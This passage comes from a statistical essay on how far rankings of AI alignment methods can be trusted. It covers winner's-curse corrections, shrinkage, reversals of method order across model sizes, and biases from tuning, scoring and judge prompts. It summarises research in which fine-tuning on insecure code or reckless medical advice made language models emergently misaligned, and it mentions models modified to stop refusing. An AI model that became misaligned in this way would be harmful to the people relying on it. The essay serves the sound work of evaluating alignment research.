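The conditional interval extends below the score of SimPO, which came last. It extends that low because ORPO only just beat the runner-up, and a score just above the cut-off is consistent with a wide range of true values, including very low ones.

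The *projection* method gives all 20 variants intervals with simultaneous 95% coverage, so ORPO's interval is valid even though ORPO was chosen for its score. However, the method does not correct ORPO's estimate. The *hybrid* method, which Andrews and colleagues recommend as the default, rules out the extreme values by applying the conditional calculation within a slightly wider projection interval. The hybrid interval has 95% coverage on average across possible winners, while the conditional interval also has 95% coverage for each particular winner.

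*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the correction to every rank and finds the opposite bias at the bottom of a table, where entries tend to look worse than they are. For SimPO, the conditional correction is less than 0.01 pp because SimPO finished three standard errors behind the next variant.

A clear winner needs little correction. In a job-training trial, the programme in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, far more than at the other 12 sites. A later study tried to copy it at 12 new sites and found an average change of −$1,135. The conditional and hybrid corrections for the winner's curse changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, and Andrews and colleagues concluded that the programme's effect really did differ between the original and new sites. When an alignment method does worse in a replication, selection is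 likewise only one possible reason.

Researchers have since looked for shorter intervals. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the hybrid intervals too conservative in its simulations. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the choice of winner. They report shorter intervals than existing approaches and almost the same quality of selection, and name model leaderboards as one use.

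These corrections need a good estimate of the noise and the scores of the losing methods, which many papers leave out. Those of Andrews and colleagues also start from a fixed list of options. An agent that reads the leaderboard before designing its next entry has no such list, so retraining is safer for searches like those of Chen and colleagues.

### Shrinkage

*Shrinkage* corrects every score in the table by moving it towards the average, and moves imprecise scores further. The corrected score is

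average + w × (score − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

The weight *w* is the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences between methods. If the true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, shrinkage removes the winner's curse on average. This works because picking the highest score adds no information beyond the scores themselves, so it does not change the best estimate of any method's true score.

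To apply this to the variants in Li's table, we leave out AlphaPO and SimPO, which scored far below the rest. The other 18 average 50.1%, and the pooled variance between runs, σ², is 5.68. Their five-run averages have a variance of 5.84. Noise should contribute 5.68 / 5, or 1.14, which leaves 4.70 for τ². The next table shows, for each number of runs, how much of its distance from the average a score keeps and what ORPO's 53.89% would become if it were based on that many runs.

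| Runs | Weight | Corrected score for ORPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 51.8 |
| 3 | 71% | 52.8 |
| 5 | 81% | 53.2 |
| 10 | 89% | 53.5 |

Shrinkage leaves the order unchanged when every method has five runs, but it can reverse the order when the number of runs differs between methods. A new variant that scored 56% in one run would drop to 52.8%, while a method that averaged 54% over five runs would drop only to 53.2% and overtake it.

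Shrinkage gives ORPO an estimate more than 2 pp higher than the hybrid method does. The hybrid method makes no assumption about how true scores are distributed, and it corrects ORPO's score heavily because DPOP was so close behind. Shrinkage uses the spread of all 18 variants, which suggests that most of ORPO's lead over the average is real.

That conclusion depends on the estimates of τ² and σ². If AlphaPO and SimPO, two very bad methods, stay in the calculation, τ² rises to 14.0 and a one-run score keeps 68% of its distance from the average instead of 45%, which makes a good single-run score look more credible. The possible fault in Li's seeds matters even more. If averaging five runs removed no noise, τ² would be close to zero and ORPO would keep only about 3% of its lead over the average.

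The assumed bell curve can also be wrong. Andrews and colleagues tested shrinkage-based intervals in simulations of neighbourhoods in the 50 largest US commuting zones, where a bell curve was an imperfect fit. The intervals' coverage ranged from 1% to just over 80% across the zones, although shrinkage reduced the winner's curse.

Shrinkage can penalise a new method that really is better. Suppose a variant's true score is 8 pp above the average, and its first run gives exactly that score. Shrinkage reduces the estimated lead to 3.6 pp, less than half the true advantage, even though the correction is right on average over all variants that get such a score.

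The objection is strongest when the new method has little in common with the others. The value of τ² above comes from small changes to one recipe, and an entirely different approach may be much better or worse than any of them. A team could estimate τ² from a wider range of methods, or use a model that shrinks some scores less than others. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) takes the second approach, giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor as well as a common one. This allows for an occasional outstanding result, but a team still can't tell from one run whether a high score came from a better method or a lucky seed.

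More runs quickly reduce the shrinkage. If the variant's average stays 8 pp above the rest over five runs, it keeps 6.4 pp of its lead, and over ten runs it keeps 7.1 pp. Shrunken scores are therefore suitable for reporting how good a method probably is, but a method with a high score from a single run is still worth testing several more times, even if shrinkage removes much of its lead.

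## Whether an order found on one base model holds on another

Retraining and shrinkage bring a method's score closer to its true value on the base model in the table. They do nothing about the method-by-model interaction, which stays the same however often a team repeats the run on that model. Researchers often write that a method "transfers" or "generalises" to other models, and they can mean three different things:

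- The second model does better with the method than without it.
- The gain is as large on the second model as on the first.
- The methods rank in the same order on both models.

Suppose method A raises one model's score by 20 percentage points (pp) and method B raises it by 15. On a second model, A adds 4 pp and B adds 6. Both methods still beat no treatment, but both gains are smaller and the order is reversed. If the gains on the second model had been 10 and 7.5 pp, the order would have held even though both gains halved. People who choose a method from a ranking need the order to hold, but most transfer tests only compare one trained model with its untrained version.

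### Five methods at four sizes

Li, whose 20 DPO variants were discussed earlier, also trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 billion (0.5B) to 7 billion parameters. Five of the methods have results at 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B. SFT trains a model on correct solutions, while DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO train it on examples of better and worse answers. The scores are percentages on GSM8K.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
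|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | not run | 81.35 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |

SimPO is last at 1.5B and first at 7B, and SFT goes from first to last. Li calls this a complete reversal. *Kendall's tau* measures how complete it is:

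tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Five methods make ten pairs, and nine of those pairs switch order between 1.5B and 7B. Only IPO and KTO keep their order, with IPO ahead, so tau is (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8. Between 0.5B and 1.5B, tau is about +0.5, but four of the five methods are within 0.7 pp of each other at 0.5B, so their order at that size means little.

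The table lets us check the three claims separately, though it again reports school maths scores rather than safety scores. At 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B, every method beats the untrained model, although SFT's lead at 7B is only eight questions out of 1,319. At 3B, SimPO scores below the untrained model.

Whether DPO's gain shrinks on the larger model depends on how it is measured. It falls from 17.9 percentage points at 1.5B to 8.0 at 7B. But the 7B model starts much closer to 100%, and DPO's gain grows from 26% to 33% as a share of the gap to 100%. SFT's gain falls sharply by both measures, from 34% of the gap to 2%.

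SGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, had the highest score in the 1.5B table, at 58.00%. At 0.5B it had trailed all five methods above except SimPO. Li did not run it on the larger models, including the 7B, because each run needs two GPUs.

### How solid the reversal is

Seed variation alone is unlikely to explain the change in order between 1.5B and 7B. The sampler fault described earlier left the 7B scores with effectively one run each. If runs at 7B vary as much as the repaired runs at 1.5B, which had a pooled standard deviation of 1.46 pp, a lead between two single runs has to exceed 4.6 pp to be distinguished from seed variation. For the three-run averages at 1.5B, the lead has to exceed 2.7 pp. Three of the nine reversed pairs pass both thresholds: SFT against SimPO, SFT against DPO, and KTO against SimPO. The other six could be ties at one or both sizes.

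The assumption about the spread may be wrong. At 3B, DPO scored 16.45% with one seed and 12.43% with the other, and KTO's single run fell between them.

A second doubt is that Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7B, so model size and type of training changed together. To separate them, Li also ran three methods with LoRA at 3B, found almost no difference from full training, and concluded that size caused the reversal. But SimPO scored 6.90% both with and without LoRA, and SFT scored 18.04% both with LoRA and in its original run without it. With ordinary seed variation, two separately trained models would get exactly the same number of questions right less than 2% of the time, so the same saved model may have produced both scores. Even if it did not, a comparison at 3B, where SimPO fails, cannot rule out that LoRA matters at 7B, where SimPO wins.

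The largest problem is that the table uses strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the required format. Li also reports a lenient score, which accepts the right number anywhere in the reply.

| Method at 7B | Strict (%) | Lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |

Lenient scoring cuts SimPO's lead over SFT from 9.4 to 0.7 percentage points and drops SimPO from first to fourth. The order at 1.5B does not change, so tau between the rankings at the two sizes rises from −0.8 to −0.2.

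Formatting may not explain all of SimPO's lead. SFT gains 3.9 pp under the lenient rule, as we would expect if some of its correct answers were in the wrong format. But SimPO loses 4.9 pp, which could not happen if the lenient rule simply accepted more answers. SimPO possibly loses points because lenient scorers commonly take the last number in a reply, so a correct answer can be marked wrong if the model keeps writing after it. If answers accepted by either rule counted as correct, SimPO would score at least 85.8% and SFT at least 80.3%, so a lead of about 5 pp might remain.

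DPO trails SFT at 1.5B and leads it at 7B under both rules, although its lead under the lenient rule, 4.7 pp, only just exceeds the margin.

At 3B, SFT and DPO improve the model under the strict scoring rule but make it worse under the lenient one. The untrained model scores 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one. After training with SFT, DPO or SimPO, it scores between 41% and 44% under the lenient rule, about 20 pp lower than before.

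Li advises practitioners to check methods at the size they will deploy, because rankings at 3B and below do not predict results at 7B. The data support that advice, but they give much weaker support to the recommendation to prefer SimPO at 7B and above, which is based on one run, one model family and the strict format.

### The size of the interaction

The same table allows a rough estimate of the interaction. For one method on one model,

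interaction = score − method's average − model's average + overall average

SimPO scored 85.82% at 7B and averaged 50.19% over 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B. The five methods averaged 81.53% at 7B, and all 15 scores averaged 54.36%. SimPO's interaction at 7B is therefore +8.5 pp. The next table gives the other interactions and how far each method's average is above or below the overall average.

| Method | Distance from overall average (pp) | Interaction at 0.5B | At 1.5B | At 7B |
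|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | +1.7 | +0.4 | +1.5 | −1.8 |
| DPO | +1.3 | +0.2 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| KTO | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 | −2.0 |
| SFT | +0.6 | +1.0 | +4.7 | −5.7 |
| SimPO | −4.2 | −2.2 | −6.3 | +8.5 |

We square the 15 interactions, add them up and divide by (5 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 8, which gives a variance of 23.2. Seed variation would contribute about 1.7 of this. Subtracting it and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 pp, three times the spread between seeds.

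If that value held generally, two methods that are equally good on average would often differ by several points on a single model. A lead on one model would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 4.6, or about 13 pp, to be good evidence that a method is better on average across models, no matter how many seeds were run.

Almost all of the 4.6 pp comes from SimPO and SFT, and some of it comes from formatting. For 1.5B and 7B, the two sizes with lenient scores for all five methods, the same calculation gives 6.5 pp with strict scoring and 3.2 pp with lenient scoring. The 0.5B model was also tested without the worked examples that the 1.5B and 7B models were given, so part of the interaction may come from that difference. Still, even 3.2 pp is about twice the seed spread, and a paper that reports five seeds on one model does not measure the interaction.

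Other comparisons show more stable orders. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), one variant of the proposed method had the highest win rate on three of four models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) reports that its leading method also beat its rivals on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Both papers proposed the method that won, and researchers have less reason to publish a result when their method loses on a second model, although Manoranjan and colleagues did publish the reversal between SHARD and RATIONAL described at the start. The first two papers therefore show that a winner sometimes keeps its place on another model, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

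### One treatment on twelve models

A study of a single treatment gives no order to check, but if it covers many models, it can show how much the effect varies between them. Schreiber and Goldstein measured emergent misalignment in 12 open models from four families, with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had each version complete 240 neutral sentences three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect is the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's. Eleven models had two seeds and one had one.

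| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06* | +4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37* |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |

An asterisk marks a significant result. The other five models had effects between −0.28 and +0.35, none of them significant.

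Schreiber and Goldstein classify the effect as consistent in two models and inconsistent in three, where only one seed showed a significant effect. "Inconsistent" overstates the variation in those three, because the effect has the same direction on both seeds in each model, and Llama-3.1-70B just missed significance on its first seed (p = 0.051). Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is more striking because its second seed shows a significant effect in the opposite direction.

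The 11 models with two seeds make it possible to separate variation between seeds from variation between models. The standard deviation between seeds of one model is 0.5 points. The standard deviation between models is 1.2 points after subtracting the seeds' contribution. The choice of model therefore accounts for about five-sixths of the variance in a single run, and the researchers would have learned much less from a second seed on the same model than from a second model.

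Larger models tended to show larger effects, with a correlation of 0.67 over 13 models including GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that this correlation depends heavily on the few largest models. Size also leaves much of the variation unexplained. DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base have the same number of parameters, but their average effects were 3.7 and 1.8.

The training data also mattered. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became significantly misaligned. Medical advice is closer to the test's questions about harm and safety, which probably explains part of the difference. So when a result fails to replicate on a new model, the particular dataset may have been too weak to misalign that model.

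The proposed remedy is to stop training early, before the misalignment appears. This worked on several models, but the right moment to stop varied. The last checkpoint without a significant effect came at step 8 of 40 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and at step 28 for Llama-3.1-70B. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A team that used Llama's stopping point for DeepSeek would have ended up with a misaligned model.

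Replication on a second model also has limited value if both experiments share a flaw. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment on Qwen2.5-14B and at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice could realign it. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Testing more base models with the original dataset might have reproduced the recovery each time without revealing its cause.

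### Methods found by AI agents

Two studies of automated research include transfer tests, and their results seem to conflict. In the earlier study, by Wen and colleagues, the agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the performance gap on chat data, with a 0.5B model as the weak teacher and a 4B model as the student.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives scores for two of the methods on other tasks. The best method stayed ahead on both, recovering 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on coding worse. The base models were the same throughout, so these results concern transfer between tasks rather than between base models.

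The only new base model was Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested there as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, it was a different method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. Nobody has reported how the most effective method, which recovered 0.97, does on a large model.

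A gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise, also does not show that the method failed, because it is compatible with either no effect or a modest one. Wen and colleagues suspect their own implementation. The method starts from the untrained model's preference between two answers, and the simple way they asked for that preference gave a signal too weak to correct any labels. The new data may also have contributed.

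They also report that ideas using reinforcement learning or in-context learning mostly failed in their experiments because the small models lacked the necessary abilities, and that those ideas might work on stronger models. A leaderboard built on a 2B model would rank these ideas near the bottom, and a team that tested only the top entries on a larger model would never find out whether they work there.

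The August 2026 study had better results. For each of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues took the method they had chosen with the hidden benchmark and ran it on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The larger model scored higher than its untrained version on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect on larger models, this would happen about once in a thousand times.

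In the paper by Chen and colleagues, the chart labels show that six of the ten transfers stayed within a model family, such as Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B. The other four crossed families, including the one with the largest increase in size, from Llama 3B to Phi 14B for power seeking. Crossing families is the harder test because models from one developer share much of their training.

One reason for the success may be that the recipes partly adapt to the model. About three-quarters of the methods the agents proposed used training examples written by the target model, so running one of these methods on a larger model produces new examples from that model's own answers.

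These results are strong evidence that the chosen methods beat no treatment on other models. They provide no evidence about the order of the methods, because only one method per failure was tested on those models. The method from the middle of the deception leaderboard, which matched the winner in the Petri audit, might have done as well or better on Gemma 9B. Chen and colleagues later worked with models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they ran new searches on them instead of carrying over the old rankings.

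| Study | Beats no treatment on another model? | Same size of gain? | Same order of methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5B to 7B | Yes for four methods, unclear for SFT | No | No |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Effect consistent in 2 of 12 models | No | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues, Sonnet 4 | Inconclusive | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, for all ten failures | Not tested | Not tested |

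The two studies by AI agents therefore do not conflict with Li's reversal. A method can improve every model it is tested on and still do worse than another method on half of them. Running the top, middle and bottom methods from each August leaderboard on the larger models would test directly whether their order holds.

### Predicting a rank on a new model

A confidence interval for an average effect becomes narrower as researchers add models. An interval for the effect on the next model does not shrink in the same way, because the next model can really be different. Such a range is a *prediction interval*. If effects follow a bell curve across models,

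prediction interval = average ± t × √(between-model variance + variance of the average)

The emergent misalignment effects of the 11 models with two seeds average 0.78 points. The between-model variance is 1.43, the variance of the average is 0.14, and the critical t value is 2.23. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −0.1 to 1.6, while the prediction interval for a new model runs from −2.0 to 3.6. With hundreds of models, the confidence interval would shrink to almost nothing, but the prediction interval would still extend more than two points either way. DeepSeek-V3.1, at 3.7, lies outside the prediction interval, so a bell curve probably fits the effects poorly.

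Neuhof and Benjamini give a method for ranks that needs no bell curve. They designed it to predict a model's rank on a new task, but it works the same way with base models in place of tasks and alignment methods in place of models. For *N* base models and one method:

1. Calculate the method's rank interval on each base model, using the pairwise tests described earlier.
2. Choose an error rate α for the variation between base models.
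3. Sort the *N* lower ends from smallest to largest and take number (*N* + 1) × α/2, rounded down.
4. Sort the *N* upper ends and take number (*N* + 1) × (1 − α/2), rounded up.

The two numbers are the ends of the prediction interval. This interval contains the method's true rank on a new base model with probability at least 1 minus α minus the error rate of the intervals in step 1.

With few base models, α cannot be small. Suppose there are three, and a fourth comes from the same population. Before anyone looks at the results, each of the four is equally likely to have the lowest lower end, so the probability that the new one has it is 1/4. The probability that the new one has the highest upper end is also 1/4. The widest interval available from the first three models runs from their lowest lower end to their highest upper end, so even that interval has an error rate of up to 50%. In general,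 α must be at least 2 / (*N* + 1).

| Base models | Smallest error rate between models | Guaranteed coverage with 95% rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 45% |
| 5 | 33% | 62% |
| 9 | 20% | 75% |
| 19 | 10% | 85% |
| 39 | 5% | 90% |

For a single base model, the same reasoning gives an error rate of 100%, so without further assumptions, a ranking on one model guarantees nothing about the ranking on another. Neuhof and Benjamini set α to 50% in their two examples, even though one had 51 datasets and the other had 47 subjects. Their intervals therefore show where a rank usually falls, not its plausible extremes.

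We apply the procedure to Li's five methods at 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B. The rank intervals below use strict scores and assume a seed spread of 1.46 pp at every size.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| IPO | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| KTO | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| DPO | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
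| SimPO | 5 | 5 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 |

Every method except DPO has a rank interval of 1 to 5, which covers all the possible ranks in a table of five methods and so cannot help anyone choose. DPO's interval is narrower, but its guarantee is just 45%.

IPO and SimPO have the same prediction interval for different reasons. IPO's intervals are wide at every size because the data cannot separate it from most of the other methods, and more seeds would narrow them. SimPO's position is certain at 0.5B and 1.5B and then changes, and more seeds would not remove that change. Neuhof and Benjamini found the same contrast between two prediction models on a benchmark of tabular data. This contrast is a good reason to publish the intervals for each base model next to the combined one.

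### Base models are not a random sample

The guarantee holds only if the new base model and the old ones are drawn at random from the same population, but nobody chooses base models that way.

Chen and colleagues preferred models with plenty of room to improve, which is sensible for a search because a method can't show much effect on a model that already behaves well. But the leaderboards therefore rank methods on small models that are unusually bad at the behavior being tested, and a method that fixes an obvious fault may do little for a model with a slight one.

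Some of the models tested also belong to the same family. Li's four model sizes are all Qwen 2.5, and Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models include pairs such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version. The smallest possible error rate for those 12 is 2/13, or 15%, if they all count as independent, but 2/5, or 40%, if models in a family behave alike and only the four families count. The right figure is probably somewhere between, since the two DeepSeek models differed by nearly two points.

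Researchers test methods on small, existing open models and hope to use them on large future models. If an effect grows with model size, as emergent misalignment seems to, applying the results to a larger model means extrapolating beyond the population that was sampled. Testing ten more 7B models would narrow the interval for models of that size, but the interval still wouldn't apply to larger ones.

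A researcher can make the guarantee easier to justify by defining a narrower population, such as open chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and choosing models from different developers within that population. Predicting each model family's results from the other families would show whether the intervals still cover the results when the developer changes.

A team with one particular model in mind can more simply take several methods from the published ranking and train them all on that model. It then doesn't have to predict how the ranking changes between base models, because it is testing the methods on the model it will use. The comparison should include some lower-ranked methods, since SimPO was last on Li's two smallest models and a team with a 7B model would have ruled it out first.

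## Errors that more runs do not remove

A team that trains every method on its own model, with many seeds, can still rank the methods incorrectly. Extra runs average out *noise*, which raises a score in some runs and lowers it in others, but they don't reduce *bias*, which moves the score in the same direction every time.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) reports that two software frameworks for AI agents appeared to differ by 48 percentage points on a multiple-choice test. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter in each reply, so it recorded a reply beginning "I can determine that" as the answer "I". One framework tended to produce long replies of this kind, while the other produced single letters. Fixing the program cut the gap to 15 percentage points. A hundred repeats with the faulty program would have reproduced the original gap. Gringras found the fault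 only by reading the replies.

If a score has a fixed bias and a standard deviation of *s* between runs, the typical error of an average over *n* runs is

typical error = √(bias² + *s*² / *n*)

The next table uses a bias of 3 pp and a known *s* of 4 pp.

| Runs | Typical error (pp) | 95% interval (pp) | Chance that the interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | ±7.8 | 88% |
| 5 | 3.5 | ±3.5 | 61% |
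| 25 | 3.1 | ±1.6 | 4% |

When measurements are biased, more runs make the average slightly more accurate but the confidence interval much less trustworthy, because it narrows around the wrong value. A bias shared equally by all methods cancels when we compare them, so only biases that differ between methods can distort a ranking.

### Adjusting for intake

Rankings of hospitals and schools are biased in this way because some hospitals admit sicker patients and some schools admit pupils with better grades. Statisticians therefore adjust the results for intake. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter compared raw and adjusted exam results for 325 schools and colleges and found a correlation of only 0.59. Some institutions with good raw results had poor adjusted ones, and vice versa.

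For the New York heart surgeons, officials used each patient's risk factors to estimate the probability of death, then worked out the death rate to expect for each surgeon:

adjusted rate = state average × observed rate / expected rate

One surgeon lost 2.11% of patients and another lost 1.57%, but the first surgeon's patients were more seriously ill, with an expected death rate of 4.11% against 2.50%. Dividing each surgeon's actual rate by the expected rate and multiplying by the state average of 2.99% gives adjusted rates of 1.54% and 1.88%, which reverses the order.

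An adjustment can only use recorded data. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter point out that secondary school results also depend on which primary school a pupil attended, that earlier test scores contain errors, and that two statistical models can fit equally well but rank institutions differently. Hospitals can also change what they record. After New York's programme began, the reported share of heart patients with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6% in two years, which raised the expected death rates and so lowered the adjusted ones.

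More patients per surgeon would not settle how much of an adjusted difference reflects quality of care. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter expected people to keep arguing about this, since nobody considered it feasible to assign patients at random.

### Unequal tuning

The alignment methods being compared may start from different base models and use different amounts of data and compute. Researchers also put different amounts of effort into tuning each method's *hyperparameters*, which are training settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). People who propose a method have more reason to tune it carefully than to do the same for the methods they compare it with.

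Machine learning has a large advantage over medicine here, because the experimenter can start every method from identical model weights and give it the same data and budget. This is better than assigning patients at random, which surgical trials do because two surgeons can't perform the same first operation on one patient.

More runs do not correct for a poorly tuned baseline. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, re-tested optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. But tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for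 models with 1.2 billion parameters.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared ordinary LoRA, a fine-tuning method, with modified versions at eight learning rates. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K and ordinary LoRA scored 52.8%. More seeds at that rate would probably have confirmed the 11-point lead, but ordinary LoRA did better than most of the modified versions when each method was run at its best rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested ten LoRA methods and also attributes much of the apparent progress to poorly chosen learning rates.

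These studies do not cover alignment methods, but tuning can be just as uneven there. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) lists the hyperparameter values considered for each method, which allow 100 combinations for the paper's own method, 24 for DPO and 120 for SimPO. If the researchers tried every combination and all were equally good, the best of 100 would beat the best of 24 by about 0.6 standard deviations through luck alone. New runs of the chosen settings would remove that luck, but not any real benefit from the wider search.

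Giving every method the same hyperparameters is unfair because their best settings can differ. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was about 0.6 for one optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. It is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning attempts, as *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) did when it tuned DPO separately for each dataset. The paper then trained its best configuration with five seeds and kept the best run, which raises the score by about 1.2 standard deviations of seed variation on average. The comparison is fair only if the rival's score is also the best of five runs.

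Even when methods are compared at equal compute, their ranking can depend on how much compute they get. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) compared training methods with equal compute on a 4-billion-parameter model, using three seeds each. The paper's own method had the lowest average at 0.8 times its default budget and the highest from 1.0 times upwards, because it needs enough compute left for ordinary training after its extra steps.

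In the August 2026 leaderboards of Chen and colleagues, all entries used the same base model and about the same training time, but some approaches were tuned more than others. For example, nearly all the sycophancy entries were variations on one approach. Other approaches got only a few attempts, so they may rank low partly because they were tuned less.

### Test settings that change the order

Even if every method gets the same training budget, researchers still have to choose how to test the resulting models. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how much these choices matter for three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi. The study varied the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the model's answers and the scoring method. Scores were based either on the answer the model wrote or on the probabilities it gave to the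 possible answers. Together, these choices produced 48 settings for most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Settings | Orders reached | Settings that go against the majority, least stable pair | Orders reached with core settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 48 | 5 | 48% | 4 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 48 | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 48 | 5 | 35% | 4 |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | 48 | 6 | 29% | 5 |
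| CrowS-Pairs (social bias) | 12 | 3 | 25% | 2 |

The core settings leave out a step-by-step prompt and the most random way of sampling answers, neither of which is a standard default for these benchmarks. The sixth order on XSTest appears only with that sampling method.

An evaluator who wanted a particular model to win on XSTest could find a setting that made it win. This does not make the ranking arbitrary, because 48 settings give many chances for an unusual order, and even a difference of one question out of 295 counts as a reversal. The share of settings that go against the majority is more informative, and on TruthfulQA it is close to the maximum of 50%. Some of that disagreement comes from mixing two kinds of scoring. All 12 settings that compared probabilities gave the same order on TruthfulQA, while the 36 that scored written answers produced four different orders.

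The judge's instructions are another setting that can change the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers with 12 prompts that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded as harmful still ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

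The order of the models changed much less. Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.89, so two prompts disagreed on average about fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. A strict prompt raises the harmful rates of most models, and the part of the increase they share does not change their order. In Zhang's published rates, only two pairs ever swap places outright, both in the middle of the table, and the reversed leads are all below 2 percentage points.

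Only the bottom end of the table, where DeepSeek ranks as the least safe model, is clearly stable, though Zhang describes both ends that way. When Zhang resampled the requests, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2, the two safest models, swapped places between prompts in about half of the samples. Changing the judge model along with the prompt lowered the average tau to 0.74, which means that about two pairs of models in 15 were ranked in opposite order.

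Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, scored 13 models' answers to five benchmarks' questions with every benchmark's scorer, to separate the effect of the questions from that of the scoring. One scorer counted nearly every answer as unsafe, so they left it out of the rankings. Changing the scorer usually moved the results more than changing the questions, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9, though they call this difference only suggestive.

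Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models throughout, and two models modified to stop refusing requests stayed among the four least safe. The models in between moved much more, including a finance model that moved across nine places. Some of this movement is expected because a model in the middle has models with similar scores on both sides, like the fertility clinics in the middle of their table.

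### From models to methods

All three studies rank models rather than alignment methods, so their percentages and tau values don't measure how often a change of settings would reorder a table of methods.

Rankings might be more stable when the methods are applied to one base model than when the models are unrelated. The trained models share most of what they learned before the methods were applied, so an awkward prompt template may affect them all alike. But their scores are also often closer together, so a smaller shift can reorder them. Methods also change the style of an answer. If one method trains a model to refuse briefly and another trains it to refuse and explain why, a scorer that penalises explanations will score the first higher. Khan and Hadfield-Menell saw scorers disagree about such answers.

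The closest evidence in these studies comes from the fine-tuned models in the crossed evaluation. The three with the least stable ranks had all been fine-tuned for specialist fields, two for finance and one for medicine. But they started from different base models and none had been trained to be safer, so they are only a rough guide.

In one comparison, DACE's lead over MAGIC on WildJailbreak almost vanished with GPT-4o as the judge. More seeds would have measured the original lead more precisely but would not have shown that it depended on the judge.

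### Sampling a setting or stating it

Some settings have many interchangeable versions. A claim that one method is safer than another is not meant to depend on the exact wording of the judge's prompt, so a team can write several wordings, use them all and treat the differences as one more source of variance. If every trained model is graded with every wording, then approximately

variance of a lead = seed variance / runs + wording variance / wordings

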